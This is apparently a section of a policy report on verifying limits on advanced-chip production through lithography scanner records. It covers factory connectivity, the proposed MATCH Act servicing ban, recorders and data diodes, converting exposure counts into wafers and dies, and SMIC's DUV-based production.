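In an air-gapped factory, the machines have no data connection to the outside. Nobody appears to publish a count of such factories. PDF Solutions says its secureWISE network reaches nearly all 300 mm production factories, so complete isolation is probably unusual among advanced ones, even if some of their scanners are unconnected. Filtered links are probably much more common. With these, the factory lets selected files out, blocks the rest, and opens remote access only when something needs fixing. A small research line or a factory that does secret military work has more reason to isolate itself completely, and can more easily tolerate slower repairs.

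Chipmakers have ordinary reasons to be careful about outside connections, since thieves could use them to steal recipes and malicious software could get in and stop production. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry virus spread through TSMC's factories and halted machines in several of them. It came in on a new machine that staff had connected without first scanning it for viruses, so isolating the factories from the internet would not have prevented it. The incident still shows why a factory's security staff might block a supplier's link at short notice and restore it weeks later.

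Owners may also fear the vendor, or a government that can give the vendor orders. In 2024 Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that the two companies could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to people familiar with the matter, ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely, and the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. The companies declined to comment. The fuller version in the Taipei Times links the shut-off to the regular servicing and updates the machines need. It also says EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so an owner that cut the connection would soon need ASML again.

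The report concerned only EUV machines, and no public evidence shows that ASML has a similar switch for DUV scanners. But an owner can't easily rule it out, because the vendor's connection, as Gerhardt describes it, can carry commands and software to the scanner as well as logs from it. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, but that addresses spying, not remote shutdown. Owners would fear a shutdown most when relations between states were at their worst, which is also when a verifier would most need the data. A factory that disconnected its scanners in a crisis might therefore be preparing to cheat, or it might only be protecting them.

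Little is public about Chinese factories' connections. The Economist puts the number of ASML's DUV machines in China in the hundreds, and ASML supplies them with servicing, spare parts and software support. Some Chinese factories very likely have a remote link, since PDF Solutions could hardly reach nearly all the world's 300 mm factories without reaching some of the many in China. Which factories have one, and what data they let out, is not known. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty would therefore have to state clearly that factories may send their records to the verifier.

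### What a ban on servicing would do

A bill before the US Congress could end much of ASML's view of scanners in China. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. It mainly aims to stop China from buying chip-making machines that it cannot make itself, but it also covers machines already in China. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), defines servicing as work done "in-person or remote" and includes diagnosis, troubleshooting and software updates. American officials would have to refuse licences for servicing at Chinese factories that make advanced chips or belong to certain companies, such as Huawei. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines.

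A softer text went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee later that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days and requires a licence for servicing. It does not order officials to refuse every application, although one of its reporting clauses suggests that refusal would be the default. Both texts exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, so ASML could keep its connections to those factories.

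The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports it. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by the office of Republican Senator Banks, reported that the bill would go into an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, whose fate was still uncertain. American Compass describes the Senate version as stronger. The measure was still a proposal on 4 December, when *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reviewed the objections to it.

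Those objections come from allies as well as from China. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls and not have them imposed. Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 3 December 2026). In April, China issued rules that allow it to take countermeasures against foreign laws of this kind. The Economist reports that China could penalize companies that comply with American export controls, which would expose ASML to punishment from one side or the other.

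Neither text mentions merely receiving machine data, but ASML collects logs to diagnose faults, and diagnosis counts as servicing. A Chinese factory would also have no reason to send logs to a company that could no longer repair its scanners, and ASML would lose another source of information when its engineers stopped visiting. Honest and dishonest factories alike would stop sending logs, and the end of servicing would be an obvious and innocent explanation.

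If servicing ended, an unknown number of DUV scanners in China could continue to expose wafers for several years with nobody outside the country receiving data from them. Supporters of the bill might answer that scanners without support will soon be useless, so nobody will need to monitor them. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, expects in *New Momentum, Old Problems* that an abrupt end to servicing would reduce the output of China's two main memory makers. Both forecasts are plausible, but a factory with reduced output still produces chips, and it might keep some scanners running by taking parts from others or finding suppliers in China. Because the committee's text requires licences, American officials could in principle permit a narrow monitoring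 link under a later treaty, which would be much harder under the original text's policy of denial.

### Substitutes for a live link

A verifier does not need a permanent connection if the scanner's records are preserved. The simplest arrangement is a local recorder, a sealed device in the factory that stores the scanner's data until inspectors come to read it. Digital signatures could show whether anyone had altered the files. If the recorder kept a one-kilobyte summary of each pass, a scanner exposing 4,000 wafers a day would generate about 1.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

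A local recorder suits an air-gapped factory because nothing enters or leaves over a network, but the verifier learns nothing between visits. If inspectors came every three months, a factory could start and finish a secret batch before they returned. They would find it in the recorder's data only if the factory had not tampered with the device, and by then the chips might be gone. The host state can also refuse to hand over the data. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the recordings from some of the agency's cameras, including those at workshops that made centrifuge parts. The cameras kept recording until Iran removed them in June 2022. The agency later concluded that it could not fully reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had produced.

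A one-way link gives the verifier fresher data without opening a path back to the scanner. The usual device, a data diode, sends light along an optical fibre from a transmitter inside the factory to a receiver outside. There is no transmitter outside or receiver inside, so commands cannot travel inwards. Nuclear power stations use data diodes to send out readings from their control systems. For a chipmaker worried about remote disabling, a data diode would be an improvement on the vendor's two-way connection, provided an engineer the chipmaker trusts can inspect the hardware.

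The diode prevents the receiver from confirming each message, which ordinary network software requires. The transmitter therefore has to send important messages more than once and number them, so that the verifier can see when one is missing. The verifier also can't request more detail from the scanner after a suspicious event. The diode doesn't limit what flows outwards, so the factory would still need to control which data it sends. Repairs would need a separate connection or a visiting engineer.

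A factory that sends its records a month late reveals less about its current orders, which competitors and investors would like to know. The delay matters little when verifying an annual cap on chips, but during a shutdown it could let a factory produce chips for a month before anybody outside noticed. It also gives the factory time to edit the files, unless it has to send a cryptographic fingerprint of each one immediately. The best compromise may be to send an hourly signal that the recorder is working, a daily count of passes, and the detailed records after a month or at the next inspection.

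All these arrangements need a rule for missing data, and European fisheries law has a useful model. Under EU rules from 2011, the captain of a fishing vessel whose satellite tracker fails has to report the ship's position by other means every four hours. Once in port, the vessel can't normally leave until the tracker works again. Captains are not presumed guilty, but the inconvenience gives them a strong reason to keep their trackers working.

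A scanner treaty could work in a similar way. The factory would announce planned interruptions in advance and explain any others within, say, 24 hours. While the link was down, the factory would report the laser's pulse count or another simple total each day, then send the stored records once the link returned. Inspectors would visit if the explanation did not fit the physical evidence, if records were missing, or if the factory's total time offline passed an agreed limit. A factory that chose to have no link would agree to more frequent visits from the start, so that being offline did not trigger an alarm every day.

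The deadline for the visit matters as much as the trigger. A wafer takes about three months to process, so inspectors who arrive within two or three days may still find the same wafers in the factory and can compare them with the recorder and the pulse counter. After several months, they might find only a machine with no sign of wrongdoing and a plausible explanation. The treaty would also have to treat refusing a visit as a violation in itself. Otherwise, a state hiding production would do better by breaking the link and keeping inspectors out than by sending records that might expose it.

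## Turning exposure counts into wafers and chips

A treaty would set its limits in chips or wafers, so the verifier has to convert the scanners' count of exposure passes into a count of wafers, and then into a count of working chips.

Counting wafer identifiers would avoid the need to convert exposures into wafers, but the factory assigns those identifiers. Chipmakers would also probably be more willing to release totals than the history of each wafer.

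### From passes to wafers

The number of finished wafers is

W = (E − R − T) / P

Here E is the total number of exposure passes, R is the number of extra passes for rework, T is the number for test wafers, and P is the number of passes it takes to finish one wafer. E and P have to cover the same machines. If E comes only from EUV scanners, P is the number of EUV passes per wafer, and DUV passes don't enter the calculation.

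Exposure counts include rework, which exposes the same wafer again, and test wafers, which never become chips. Factories use test wafers to calibrate scanners, approve new machines and develop new processes, and on a new type of machine they can make up much of the total. Intel, for example, has put more than a million wafers through its High-NA scanners, a newer type of EUV machine with an NA of 0.55. ASML says this figure includes machine certification, testing, research and development, and production of selected layers for some of Intel's processors. ASML does not say how many wafers were used for each purpose, so the figure shows very little about Intel's output.

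The word "wafers" in such figures is also misleading, because the industry counts a wafer each time a scanner exposes it. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) puts the worldwide High-NA total at more than 1.35 million wafers. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports the same number as a count of wafer exposures, which is the safer reading.

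The formula also assumes that the factory starts and finishes every wafer within the period. Some wafers break or fail a measurement partway through, but their passes stay in the total. Timing can cause a larger error, since a wafer takes about three months to process. Suppose a factory is empty on 1 January and starts 1.2 million wafers at a steady rate over the year, finishing 0.9 million by 31 December. If the passes are evenly spaced, the 0.3 million unfinished wafers will have had half their passes on average, and the formula will give 1.05 million. In a factory that has run at the same rate for years, the unfinished wafers at the start and end of the year cancel out.

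### From wafers to chips

The number of working chips is

C = W × D × Y

where D is the number of dies per wafer and Y is the yield. The usual estimate of D is

D = πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. That overstates the number, because rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle. The second term corrects for the incomplete dies around the edge by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

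The largest AI processors have dies of about 800 mm². For a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies. About 640 phone chips of 100 mm² would fit on the same wafer. The formula leaves out the narrow gaps where the factory saws the dies apart, and it includes the whole wafer as usable area. If the outer 3 mm is unusable, only 61 of the large dies fit.

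The scanner's record of the field layout is more exact, but it isn't a count of dies either. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of lithography conference slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), says that ASML rates the speed of its EUV scanners on wafers with 96 full fields. At 26 by 33 millimetres each, 96 fields cover about 82,000 mm², but the wafer has an area of only 71,000 mm², so many of the fields must hang over the edge. A verifier who counted one large die per field would overstate output by half or more.

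A treaty would also have to define "chip". Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for instance, each combine two large dies in one package, so a factory's output in dies can be twice its output in processors.

### A factory with 20 EUV scanners

Suppose a factory has 20 EUV scanners, each of which completes 200 passes an hour and is productive 70 percent of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, they make

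20 × 200 × 8,760 × 0.7 ≈ 24.5 million passes.

If each wafer needs 20 EUV passes, the factory finishes about 1.2 million wafers a year, ignoring rework and test wafers. With 800 mm² dies and a 60 percent yield, 38 of the 64 dies on each wafer work, so the factory would produce about 47 million working dies a year.

The example factory would be very large, supplying about a seventh of world demand for advanced logic (processors and similar chips at 7 nm and below). Harchandani (2024), in *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, a presentation to ASML's investors, put that demand at about 700,000 wafers a month in 2025.

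Rework and testing would reduce the estimated output. Chipmakers seldom publish their rates for either, but if 3 percent of passes were rework and 5 percent were tests, the estimate would fall from 1.23 million wafers to 1.13 million. The estimate therefore depends on how the factory labels each pass. Relabeling 1 percent of all passes from production to testing would lower it by about 12,000 wafers.

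### Passes per wafer at current nodes

Twenty EUV passes is realistic for today's most advanced logic. Harchandani gives an average of 19 to 21 in 2025. At that average, the example factory would produce between 1.17 and 1.29 million wafers. Silicon Matter's newsletter article *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* forecasts 20 or more EUV layers at N2, TSMC's 2 nm node.

DRAM, the main type of computer memory and the kind used in high-bandwidth memory, needs far fewer passes per wafer, an average of 5 in Harchandani's figures for 2025. The same 24.5 million passes would be enough for 4.9 million DRAM wafers. Using a single conversion factor for all EUV scanners would therefore give very inaccurate wafer counts, although a verifier is unlikely to confuse logic with DRAM because they usually come from different factories.

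The factor will also change over time. Harchandani expects the averages to reach 25 to 30 for logic and 7 to 10 for DRAM by 2030. Those figures count one High-NA exposure as two ordinary EUV exposures, which makes sense for forecasting sales, but a scanner log would record it as one. A future logic wafer with 18 ordinary EUV passes and 5 High-NA passes would count as 28 exposures by ASML's method, while the scanners would record 23. A verifier who divided the recorded total by 28 would undercount the wafers by 18 percent.

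Even two wafers of the same product can be printed on different types of scanner. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both High-NA and standard EUV scanners. If a verifier collected records only from the standard scanners, passes per wafer would appear to fall whenever Intel moved a layer to a High-NA machine. The totals need to include passes on both types, and the factory needs to declare which layers it prints on each.

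### How fast scanners really work

The example's 200 passes an hour falls between the ratings of ASML's two most recent standard EUV models. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, rates the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour and the older NXE:3600D at 160. Published ratings sometimes differ. The company's chief executive gives 230 for the NXE:3800E in the same report, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives an initial 195, upgradable to 230. The annual report rates the High-NA EXE:5200B at 175, but TrendForce reports that it reached 135 in acceptance tests.

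Part of the difficulty is that the scanner's speed depends on the job. The figure of 220 applies to a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A layer that needs more light takes longer because the scanner has to sweep each field more slowly.

The assumption of 70 percent productive time is optimistic. SemiWiki, an industry website, put the availability of the NXE:3600D at about 93 percent in 2022, but availability includes time when a scanner is ready to work but waiting for wafers. Maas and colleagues report that, in the best results from customers' factories, one NXE:3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022, and one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week that June. Running constantly at its rated 160 wafers an hour, the machine would expose 3,840 a day, so even the best week reached only about 76 percent of the maximum.

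The slides also contain ASML's totals for all its EUV scanners, so the example can be compared with ordinary use. Customers had exposed 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022, an increase of 52 million in one year. ASML had shipped 127 machines by the start of that year and 181 by the end, an average of 154. Each machine therefore made about 340,000 passes on average, little more than a quarter of the 1.2 million assumed in the example. Many of the 154 were probably still being installed, doing research or running at the lower speeds of earlier models.

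The table applies these figures to a factory with 20 scanners. Every row uses 20 EUV passes per wafer, and the rows based on a speed rating also use the 70 percent productive time.

| Assumption about each scanner | Passes a year, in millions | Wafers a year, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 an hour (the example) | 24.5 | 1.23 |
| 220 an hour (NXE:3800E) | 27.0 | 1.35 |
| 160 an hour (NXE:3600D) | 19.6 | 0.98 |
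| The record week of 2022, kept up all year | 21.2 | 1.06 |
| The average for all EUV machines in 2022 | 6.8 | 0.34 |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. A verifier who could only count the machines in a factory, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, would be left with most of that range. Exposure logs remove this part of the uncertainty because they record the number of passes, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how heavily the factory used its scanners.

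Electricity use offers a rough check on the count of 24.5 million wafer passes. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass for the NXE:3800E in 2025, down from 5.9 the year before. At the 2025 rate, the example factory's scanners would use about 135 gigawatt-hours a year. The rate is not constant, since it fell between those two years and a scanner also uses power when idle. A meter reading could therefore support the count but not confirm it to the nearest million.

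### The totals ASML already compiles

ASML's fleet-wide count shows that somebody already collects E, at least for EUV. The total reached 124 million by the end of March 2023, according to Maas and colleagues. SemiWiki reported about 70 million a year earlier, which fits the same series. These totals must count passes rather than separate wafers, because Harchandani forecast that advanced logic and DRAM together would need only about 29 million wafers a year in 2025, far below the 52 million that ASML counted in 2022.

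The slides also include data on individual machines. One chart gives the number of EUV scanners that exposed more than half a million wafers in a calendar year: 1 in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. To draw it, ASML needed an annual count for at least each busy machine. Another chart gives the highest daily count from any single machine for each week from 2018 to early 2023. ASML would need frequent data from many machines to identify the fastest one each week. The slides don't show whether the counts arrive over the remote link or customers supply them. A verifier would need to know, because counts supplied by the factory would be no more independent than its other declarations.

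ASML's annual report says customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025. Bits&Chips reports that the total had reached 1.35 million by mid-July 2026, with ten systems running at four customers.

A treaty body could multiply each factory's declared wafers by the passes each wafer needs, add up the results, and compare the sum with ASML's total. If ASML had counted many more passes than the declarations required, at least one factory would need to explain the difference. The published totals are much too coarse for this test because they combine all customers and are rounded to the nearest million. A million EUV passes is enough for 50,000 logic wafers, or 1.9 million working dies of the size in the example. But ASML apparently has unrounded figures for each machine, and with those the treaty body could test each factory separately.

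The per-machine figures would also show whether a factory was unusual. The 51 busiest machines of 2022 together made at least 25.5 million passes, about half the world total, so the other machines were much less active. A factory whose scanners made 340,000 passes each would be average for that year, but its operator might still be hiding something if the machines were new and the operator claimed to be running them at full capacity.

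### How uncertainty in the inputs spreads

With an exact count of passes, the largest remaining uncertainty in the number of wafers is usually P, the number of passes per wafer. If the verifier knows only that a wafer needs between 15 and 25 EUV passes, the example's 24.5 million passes correspond to between 1.0 million and 1.6 million wafers. Because the pass count is divided by P, the range is not symmetric around the estimate for 20 passes per wafer. Five fewer passes per wafer would add about 409,000 wafers to that estimate, and five more would remove about 245,000.

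The uncertainty grows when the verifier converts wafers to chips. If the yield could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, the factory's output could be anywhere from 31 million to 73 million working dies. The verifier should work with this full range because a factory that wants to hide chips can bias all its errors in the same direction. A narrower range would be reasonable if the errors were honest and independent, since they would then partly cancel out.

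A factory could hide wafers by overstating P. If wafers in the example factory really needed 20 passes and the factory declared 25, its logs would support a declaration of 981,000 wafers, and another 245,000 would go undeclared, even if every log entry were genuine. To test the declared figure, inspectors could follow a few lots through the factory and count their passes. They would have to choose the lots themselves, and the job would take about three months. They could also compare the EUV total with the DUV total. ASML says DUV scanners still print the majority of layers in microchips, so an advanced wafer also goes through many DUV passes. If the declared number of wafers fitted the EUV total but not the DUV total, at least one of the declared pass counts per wafer would be wrong.

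### Why the scanner can't supply the yield

A factory learns which dies work by touching each one with fine probes and testing its circuits. This happens after the last layer is complete, which can be weeks after the wafer's final exposure and months after its first. Many defects arise outside the scanner. An etching tool may cut too deep, or a particle may land on the wafer while it waits for its next step. The scanner records some warning signs, such as poor focus or bad alignment, but a die can still fail after perfect exposures or work despite a slightly blurred layer.

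Yield also depends on the size of the die. The simplest model, which engineers call the Poisson model, assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer:

Y = e^(−S × D₀)

D₀ is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. A yield of 60 percent for an 800 mm² die corresponds to about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. In the same factory, a 100 mm² die would have a yield of about 94 percent. If D₀ doubled, the large die's yield would fall to 36 percent and the small die's to 88 percent. The scanners would make the same number of passes in all four cases.

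A large AI processor die can count as working even if it has defects. Designers include spare circuits, and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty part and sell the die as a slightly slower product. The yield therefore depends partly on what customers will accept.

All this makes yield tempting to falsify. If the example factory declared a yield of 40 percent instead of 60, it could hide almost 16 million working dies a year, and the verifier could not detect this from scanner records. The verifier would need the results from the test machines or would have to count dies as they left for packaging.

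A treaty could avoid the need for a yield figure by capping wafers, or dies printed, instead of working chips. But such a cap would favour states with better factories. A state with a 60 percent yield would get three times as many working chips from the same quota as a state with a 20 percent yield, and the second state would surely object. China's most advanced production appears to have much lower yields than Taiwan's, so this would be a real obstacle in negotiations.

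### SMIC and the DUV route

Advanced chips are much harder to count in a factory that makes them without EUV. The main example is SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has sold 7 nm chips since 2022 and makes AI processors for Huawei. EUV exposures are almost always for advanced chips, but DUV scanners print everything from 7 nm processors to much older chips, so a DUV total can include both.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of SMIC's pass counts. Fedasiuk and Torres wrote it for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls. They estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV scanners from ASML in 2024. Most of these can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Running nonstop at the lower speed, each machine would make 2.4 million passes a year. At 70 percent productive time, the 90 machines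 would make about 152 million passes a year.

Fedasiuk and Torres say a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a factory without EUV has to double or quadruple the exposures for about a dozen of the most critical layers. If the 80 steps don't already include those repeats, doubling a dozen layers brings the total to 92 passes, and quadrupling them to 116. The 152 million passes would then be enough for 1.3 to 1.65 million wafers.

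But a factory doesn't need its best scanners for every layer. It can print the coarser layers on cheaper DUV machines, which would not be among the 90. If the immersion scanners printed only the dozen critical layers, each wafer would need 24 to 48 passes on them, and the same 152 million passes would be enough for 3.2 to 6.3 million wafers. The highest estimate so far is almost five times the lowest, although all assume the same number of passes. *The Lithography Loophole* estimates several million wafers. This is reasonable for what the machines could produce if they were used for nothing else, but many of them went to companies that make older chips or memory.

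At 5 nm, which SMIC is developing, the factory would have to split more layers into multiple exposures, and SMIC hasn't published how many passes each wafer would need. Yield would also be lower, and the American Enterprise Institute report cites estimates as low as 20 percent. At that yield, a wafer of 800 mm² dies would produce about 13 working chips, compared with 38 in the EUV example. A verifier who assumed the EUV example's 60 percent yield would estimate three times SMIC's real output.

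The total is even less informative when a factory makes more than one kind of wafer. Suppose a 7 nm wafer needs 100 DUV passes and an older 28 nm wafer needs 40. A factory that reports 100 million passes might have made 1 million 7 nm wafers, 2.5 million 28 nm wafers, or some mix of the two. The verifier can't determine the mix from the total alone, and a third product would add another unknown.

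The production that matters for AI is also small compared with the capacity of China's DUV fleet. Fedasiuk and Torres give Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies. With 800 mm² dies and the pessimistic yield of 20 percent, this would take 125,000 wafers and between 11.5 and 14.5 million passes. Seven to nine of the several hundred immersion scanners China already has could do this. A change in demand for car or phone chips could easily move the national total of passes by more than that.

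### Wafers that change buildings

At SMIC, it is also hard to say where one factory ends and another begins. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed link with an automatic overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States restricts exports to one building, which makes advanced chips. The other could import many of the same machines because it officially makes only older chips. Patel and colleagues think it obvious that the two buildings share work. The bridge makes sharing work easy, but they don't present records of wafers crossing it.

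Because of the bridge, a verifier can't rely on the relationship between E and P. If a wafer needs 100 passes and gets 30 of them in the second building, the first building's scanners record only 70. Dividing their total by 100 would undercount the wafers by 30 percent, even if neither building altered its records. The other 30 passes would appear in the second building's total, where they would look like ordinary work on older chips.

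The same thing could happen without a bridge, since factories can move wafers between sites in sealed carriers. Patel and colleagues describe other pairs of neighbouring Chinese factories that nominally belong to different companies, including one in Huawei's network whose clean room is across the street from a restricted chipmaker's. They argue that export controls should treat all factories in China as interchangeable. A production treaty doesn't need to go that far, but it should at least treat buildings that exchange unfinished wafers as one factory, and require a record of every carrier that enters or leaves.

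A verifier could avoid much of this arithmetic by counting exposures for a single layer. Every wafer of a given product needs the layer that forms the transistor gates, for example, and the factory could designate one exposure of that layer to count. The number of those exposures, minus rework, tests and scrap, would equal the number of wafers, regardless of how many other passes the wafers needed or where those took place. The method works equally well for EUV and DUV, and it separates 7 nm wafers from 28 nm ones on the same scanner. But the verifier has to recognize the designated exposure in the logs, and so far only the factory's own labels identify it.

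## Telling what was made from recipes and reticle identifiers

A factory can give a recipe or reticle any name, but the chip it is making limits which scanner settings it can use. The field must fit the die, there must be enough passes to build every layer, and the light must suit the width of the lines. A verifier could therefore ignore the names and try to infer the product from the settings.

The verifier would most want to know the die's size and its process node. American export controls already use both to estimate how many transistors a die has. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry multiplies the die's area by the transistor density that the node allows. Foundries must presume that any logic chip at the 16/14 nm node or below is a restricted AI chip. One way to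 overcome the presumption is for the foundry or an approved packaging company to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the density at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, a version of TSMC's 3 nm node, and 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production. At those densities, a single die would reach 30 billion transistors at 134 mm² on N3P and 265 mm² on SMIC's process.

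Most of these inferences are untested. Lithography papers explain how to choose settings for a known pattern, but a verifier would have to infer the pattern from the settings.

### How large the die is

The recorded field size is an upper limit on the size of the die, unless the factory joins two exposures together. A lower limit is harder to find because factories save scanner time by fitting as many small dies as they can into each field. A full field of 858 mm² could hold one AI processor of 850 mm² or eight phone chips of 100 mm².

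A field shorter than the scanner's maximum can indicate a minimum die height. Suppose the recorded field is 26 mm tall and the scanner allows 33 mm. The factory could have added another row of dies if they fit in the remaining 7 mm, so the dies are probably more than 7 mm tall. A full 33 mm field gives no such minimum. This inference assumes that the factory packs its reticles efficiently, and no published study appears to have checked it against production data.

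The recipe may also record the layout. *Semiconductor Processing Tool and Methods of Operation*, a patent, describes a recipe that identifies which fields contain dies, so a verifier could exclude those that don't. The recipe's figure for the number of dies in each field is less dependable. RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020), a university laboratory's instructions for an older ASML machine, lists this number among the job settings. But according to UCSB Nanofab's *ASML Job Set Up Guide*, operators can enter more than one die to make the machine print partial fields at the wafer's edge. An entry of "one" might mean only that the operator did not want partial fields. The map that guides the saw or the electrical tester is better evidence, because a factory that used a false map would cut through its own chips.

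High-NA scanners complicate the upper limit. *Intel has championed High NA EUV chipmaking tools* (Tom's Hardware) explains that they print half-size fields, so one exposure covers at most about 429 mm². SemiAnalysis notes that a large die, such as a graphics processor (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, must be stitched together from more than one exposure. The same die could therefore appear as one field in an ordinary scanner's records and two in a High-NA scanner's. TSMC (2026) and ASML want to solve this with larger masks, but don't expect them to be ready for production until 2033. Until then, a verifier should use the largest field that any scanner printed on the wafer as the upper limit.

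### What the passes suggest about the node

The split between EUV and DUV passes gives a rough idea of the node. About 20 EUV passes point to the most advanced logic, while a handful could mean memory or an earlier generation of logic. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry", but the foundry already knows which process it ran. An outsider would have to use the factory's own tracking data to combine records from many scanners into one wafer's history, then compare that history with a known product's.

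The order of the passes would help with that comparison. The transistors and lowest wiring, which need the finest patterns, come first, and the coarser wiring follows. But neighbouring nodes have similar sequences, and companies sometimes move a layer from one type of scanner to another. A sequence could probably distinguish a 3 nm wafer from a 28 nm one, but a verifier should not expect it to distinguish 5 nm from 4 nm.

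On a wafer with no EUV passes, the best sign of an advanced node is multi-patterning. Several DUV passes close together, with the same field layout and high-resolution settings, suggest that the factory split one layer between reticles.

Another technique, self-aligned patterning, would leave much less trace in the scanner's records. The factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The film on each side remains, so each printed line becomes two. Repeating the process gives four. Deposition and etching machines do the extra work, and the scanner may record only one pass for the lines and another to trim them. Scanner records alone can therefore make a wafer look less advanced than it is.

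### What the light shows about the pattern

The illumination settings have a direct physical link to the pattern. When light passes through closely spaced lines on a reticle, it splits into several beams, and the lens has to collect at least two of them to form an image. The image stays sharp over the greatest range of focus when those two beams enter the lens at equal distances from its centre. An article in Semiconductor Digest shows that engineers can calculate the best illumination from this condition. For a dipole, which lights the reticle from two opposite sides, the result is

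σ = λ / (2 × p × NA)

Here p is the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. σ describes how far from the centre of the lens the light enters, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge. Under RIT's instructions, the operator enters the illumination mode, NA and σ for each image, so a verifier with the job file could solve for p. On a DUV scanner with an NA of 1.35, a σ of 0.9 corresponds to a pitch of 79 nanometres, or lines about 40 nanometres wide, and a σ of 0.5 corresponds to lines about 71 nanometres wide.

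The answer applies to only one pitch on the reticle. Engineers usually optimize the angle for the smallest pitch and accept worse results at other pitches, according to KLA-Tencor (2002), a maker of inspection equipment. That suits a verifier, who mainly wants to know about the finest features. But the factory may have chosen an angle that compromises between pitches, and self-aligned patterning could have made the lines on the finished chip two or four times denser than those the scanner printed.

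The shape of the illumination also gives clues to the kind of layer. *Got a Litho Question?* (Mack, 2004) puts the practical limit for dipole illumination at a k₁ of about 0.28, close to the theoretical minimum, but a dipole prints lines in only one direction. A dipole setting therefore suggests a layer of fine parallel lines. For contact holes, which connect one level of a chip to the next, Semiconductor Digest describes sources that combine a ring or four poles with a central spot. Such clues might help a verifier find the gate layer whose exposures it wants to count. The latest scanners can also use irregular shapes that software calculates for one mask. The formula doesn't work for these shapes. An unusual shape might still identify the pattern, but this idea also needs testing.

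Dose is a weaker clue because it depends heavily on the photoresist, so two factories may print the same lines with quite different doses. It is more useful within one factory, where a lasting change on a supposedly unchanged layer would warrant an explanation.

Measured overlay is easy to misread because it depends as much on the scanner as on the chip. SemiAnalysis reports an overlay of 0.6 nanometres between a High-NA machine and an ordinary EUV machine, and those machines would presumably align an undemanding layer just as well. The overlay limit that triggers rework is a better guide, since finer features tolerate only smaller errors. That limit is usually in the factory's process-control software, so a verifier would have to ask for it separately.

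### Memory or logic

The number of different reticles should help distinguish memory from logic. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Embracing Chaos*, say that a 5 nm design at TSMC needs about 81 masks and that one factory runs dozens or hundreds of designs a year. At 81 masks each, 100 designs would need about 8,100 reticles. DRAM has far fewer levels of wiring than logic, and a memory factory makes a few designs in enormous quantities. A verifier would expect a memory factory to use far fewer patterns and to expose many more wafers with each.

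Counting identifiers across the factory would overstate the number of patterns, because a factory may own several copies of one reticle and, as Patel and Ahmad note, must sometimes remake reticles. It is safer to follow one wafer and count the different reticles used to expose it.

The type of scanner is not enough to tell logic from memory. ASML (2026) reports that Samsung plans to use High-NA machines for DRAM, so even the most advanced scanner may be printing memory. The reticle count would not easily separate high-bandwidth memory from ordinary DRAM either. One of the American rule's tests for advanced DRAM is whether the finished die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that let manufacturers stack memory dies. Etching machines make the holes for these vias, so their records would be more useful than the scanner's.

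### Tying a reticle identifier to a design

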